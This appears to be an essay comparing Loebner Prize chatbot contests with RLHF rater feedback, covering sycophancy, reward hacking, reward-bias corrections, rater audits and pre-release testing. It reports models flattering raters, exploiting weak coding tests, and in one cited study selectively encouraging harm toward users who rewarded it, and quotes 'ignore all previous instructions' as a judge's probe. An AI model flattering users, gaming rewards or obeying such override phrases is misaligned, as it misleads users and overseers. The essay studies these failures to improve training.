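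Uniformly stricter raters would not change the result of RLHF either. In the formula for a trained model's odds, only the difference between two answers' rewards matters. If every answer to a request loses one point, the differences stay the same and training produces the same model. New raters or rules help only if they change which answers score higher, or by how much.

### The 2007 screening questions

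The 2007 rules offered a way to change the order. One sample question said that John was older than Mary and Mary older than Sarah, then asked who was oldest. Another asked what use a taxi was. The organisers also specified facts for programs to rely on, such as the starting time and the number of rounds, according to the rules reprinted by Chip Vivant.

A chatbot can't correctly answer a question about who is oldest with a joke or a change of subject, so questions like these remove the advantage of evasion. However, they affect the result only as much as the contest's rules and judges allow. Ultra Hal, the 2007 winner, was among the chatbots that failed Mohan Embar's question about an orange and the moon. In 2008 the judges showed little interest in the reasoning that Embar had built into Chip Vivant.

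Embar concluded that the contest drew programs towards a "local minimum", a design that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists. Adding another canned reply helped at once, while making a program able to reason took months and could leave it less entertaining in the meantime. An acquaintance told him that contests tempt people into shortcuts they later regret.

### Odd remarks and small talk

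Judges who can ask anything may not ask useful questions. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, classified what judges did in their side-by-side games. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The judges did best when they said something strange to see how their partner would react, or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", which a language model might obey but a person would probably find puzzling. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. The 1991 rules encouraged small talk and forbade odd remarks, so they would have kept judges from using the tactics that best expose today's models.

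Few judges used the successful approaches, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. But knowing more about language models, or using chatbots more often, did not consistently improve accuracy. The Finnish test of ChatGPT 5.2 also suggests that technique matters. Segersven and Henttonen found that when judges relied on what they knew or assumed about language models, they were right seven more times than they were wrong in 24 attempts, though chance could explain that result. Yet half the judges started with language, the clue that misled them most.

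The best questions for exposing a model may depend on the group it is imitating. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Questions about experience could therefore work in a specialised community even though they worked badly in Jones and Bergen's games.

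### Clues that judges miss

A judge can fail to spot a machine because its answers contain no clues or because the judge overlooks them. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities. They asked people and GPT models to explain characters' behaviour in short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. More than 3,800 judges then compared human and AI answers, seeing one of each for the same story. Some had to pick the AI's answer and others the person's.

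The table shows how well judges could tell the answers apart. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, higher scores are better, and a negative score means the judge tended to choose the wrong answer.

| Judge | AI answers came from | Asked to find the AI | Asked to find the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
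| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

A simple statistical model could still tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, using clues such as length, punctuation and typing errors. GPT-5 used these clues well, but people mostly missed them. GPT-4 scored below zero in one task because it judged longer answers to be human, when the human answers were actually shorter.

The wording of the task also mattered. People were better at telling GPT-5's answers from a person's when Zhao and colleagues asked them to find the AI rather than the person, even though finding one identifies the other. Frequent chatbot users had an advantage only when asked to find the AI. Contest organisers could therefore get more accurate verdicts by giving judges that instruction. But these judges read short answers and couldn't ask questions, so the gain might not carry over to conversations.

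### Shieber's springs and Loebner's reply

Shieber thought no change to the rules would fix the Loebner Prize. He argued that a good technology prize needs a clear goal just beyond what people can already do. His example was the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which Henry Kremer set up in 1959 and a team won in 1977 by flying a half-mile figure of eight. In his view, the Loebner Prize had no clear scientific goal, and human conversation was far beyond the technology of the time.

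Shieber imagined a flying contest in 1492 that had to award a prize every year. Someone wins the first contest with big springs on his shoes. There is no time to invent the aerofoil before the next contest, so everyone builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the organiser announces that flight has made little progress, although scientists have meanwhile learned a great deal about anatomy and birds. Shieber had heard the real contest's director, Robert Epstein, say something similar about the 25 years since ELIZA. He added that "bigger springs had prevailed" when PC Therapist won again in 1992.

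An easier task would not solve the problem either. At conferences where programs competed to extract information from messages, Shieber saw entrants turn to keyword-spotting and templates because these did better in the short term than more sophisticated methods. He instead proposed an occasional award for important discoveries, with experts judging the ideas rather than a program's performance.

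Loebner replied that holding the contest every year gave people time to pursue long-term goals, because there would always be another one. He added that entrants only had to beat one another, and that weak winners would encourage others to enter. He also defended the springs, arguing that an early attempt to fly with them might have taught people about stress and strain and led to more comfortable coaches. He saw no problem with open questions as long as the judges were choosing the best of several obviously artificial programs.

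He was right that a ranking lets a contest run before any program can pass the test, but the winner may be no closer to passing. Embar's experience supports Shieber, since the reliable prize that brought him into the contest did not reward his long-term work. Language models, which eventually passed, came from research outside the contest. Shieber's argument also applies to RLHF when raters must judge answers they can't check. Raters then reward whatever makes answers look better soonest, and a model can be trained on their ratings long before it can do the task well.

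### Better instructions for raters

Developers using RLHF can choose raters with more expertise or tell raters what to look for. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers on a 2022 project decide what "helpful" meant. That same year, DeepMind's researchers asked raters whether answers broke specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice.

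Clear criteria can help people recognise sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people separately labelled 48 exchanges by considering whether the user had given a cue, whether the answer had shifted to match it, and whether the shift had made the answer worse. On average, two labellers agreed on the final label 86% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67. Two of the three had also helped write the paper, so ordinary raters might agree less.

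Instructions like these would discourage flattery and undeserved agreement. Even a modest improvement could matter, because training magnifies small differences in raters' preferences. But the instructions do not help a rater recognise an invented statistic. An expert might, though the experts whose ratings Findeis and colleagues studied still favoured verbose answers almost as much as other people did.

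### Written principles and their loopholes

Some developers write principles for an AI to apply when it scores answers. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis of sycophancy as an argument for such feedback, because it doesn't have to inherit the raters' biases. AI models can also write guidelines for judging answers. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), models described what kind of task each pair of answers involved, how objective and controversial it was, what qualities people would want, and how to choose between the answers. People checked the quality of a random sample of 500 descriptions.

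Principles can rule out a tactic that someone has named, such as giving a false excuse for not answering. They are less reliable against tactics that comply with their wording. The Boston committee's principle against trickery applied only to judges, and Weintraub met the rule that each entrant must choose a topic by choosing "whimsical conversation". A principle can also reward the behaviour that developers want to prevent, as Claude Opus's marking instructions for supportiveness did.

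### Help from an AI

An AI assistant can look up facts for a rater or point out mistakes. With that help, a judge at the Royal Society might have noticed that Eugene Goostman was wrong about who was president of Ukraine. The assistant would have had nothing to check in PC Therapist's jokes.

The help can also mislead raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged whether sentences were factually correct, with different kinds of assistance. On sentences the AI had got wrong, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than raters without help. Showing the AI's confidence as well did not prevent this. Search results alone, or a debate about the sentence, did not mislead raters when the AI was wrong, but did not help them when it was right either. The researchers suggested that raters may have ignored both.

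Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was much better than people at identifying AI answers, but its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices. A rater who checked GPT-5's verdict by reading its explanation could therefore be checking reasons that don't fully account for the verdict. AI help would make false claims riskier for the model being judged, but it could also give the model advising the raters new influence over their decisions.

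### Audits of what raters reward

Developers can look for biases in ratings before training on them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks data down into a limited set of recurring features. Researchers could then describe these features in words and measure which ones raters rewarded, without deciding beforehand what to look for.

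Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while raters in two other data sets, one of them Anthropic's, disliked them. Arena's users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. The study also provides unusually direct evidence that an audit can improve a model. When the researchers reversed the labels on the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% and general performance did not decline.

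In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) compressed people's choices into a short list of written principles that would reproduce them. A developer who found "prefer the answer that agrees with the user" on such a list could correct the data before training.

Checking whether raters agree with one another is not enough, because they can share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where each group works under similar conditions. If the correlation between two ratings from the same group is 0.1, the raters provide as much independent information as:

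1,000 / (1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 48 people

The figures are invented, since nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose comparing a model's replies to distressed users with its replies to neutral questions. If distressing work makes raters reward reassurance, the model's extra validation should appear mainly in its replies to distressed users. They have not yet made this comparison, and finding that pattern would not prove that the raters' distress caused it.

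In a contest, an audit like Movva and colleagues' might have shown that judges were rewarding jokes instead of answers. Someone would still have had to decide whether that was a fault, because a joke can be a good reply. Audits are also worse at finding a tactic that works on only a few people, since it may hardly affect the overall pattern of ratings.

### When a correction moves the problem

After finding a bias, developers can subtract its effect from the reward, as with Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. But Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a correction can push training towards a different fault.

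They trained a small Llama model with one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models and added a penalty for length:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8, and repeated the training four times at each setting. Raising the penalty had these effects:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
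| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The model became briefer, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Training without the length penalty did not change its confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both problems. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discourages the model from expressing doubt because doing so takes extra words. Scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so the test did not reveal the loss of accuracy. The model's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

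Length and sycophancy can also be linked. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, and the replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalising length could therefore favour endorsement in some settings, although it did not in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that developers can't tell whether correcting a biased reward will work just by testing the corrected reward on a fixed collection of answers. The same test results could appear whether the correction removes the bias, replaces it with another or makes answers worse. Developers also have to train a model with the corrected reward, or use it to select a model's answers, and see what else changes. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias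 without creating another. In five cases, quality fell in at least one setting.

HeX is a similar case from the contests. Stopping it from repeating itself took only a larger supply of tricks and gave it no understanding. A corrected reward can likewise stop a model from padding its answers without stopping it from bluffing in shorter ones.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace opinions with a check, such as running a computer program or comparing an answer with the known solution. Charm, evasive replies and a persona that excuses ignorance don't help a chatbot pass such a check. The 2018 Loebner selection round came close to this by scoring each answer to a set list of questions, although people still did the scoring.

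Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward based on a check favours wrong answers, the check is at fault. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, which rewarded a model for passing only two easy tests, shows how this can happen. More thorough tests would make the reward harder to exploit.

Training a model on answers that a program can check also leaves its behaviour outside the task largely unchanged. One of the three models that Yang and colleagues compared became more sycophantic during this kind of training. Many of the requests where flattery matters most, such as those for advice about a quarrel, have no answer that a program could check.

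### Tests before release

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. A test before release, unlike a reward, can lead a developer to delay or abandon a model that users enjoy. It would be most useful for catching obvious faults, such as praising bad ideas or accepting a false correction.

Testers can also compare conversations, which Loebner judges could not do. By comparing them, Saygın noticed that Converse followed a fixed script, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models are more agreeable when they have a profile of the user.

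Ordinary conversations may miss the problem, as small talk failed to identify the models in Jones and Bergen's games. Testers need to challenge correct answers, state false beliefs confidently and pose as users whom a model might treat differently. Even then, they could overlook a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged harm only when talking to the 2% of users who rewarded it.

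Developers may also prepare a model to pass a test without fixing the wider problem, much as Hutchens prepared HeX for trick questions. If they train the model on examples that resemble a published sycophancy test, a better score may show only that it has learned to handle such examples. New questions would give a fairer result, as would conversations with real users after release, provided somebody checks more than whether the users were pleased.
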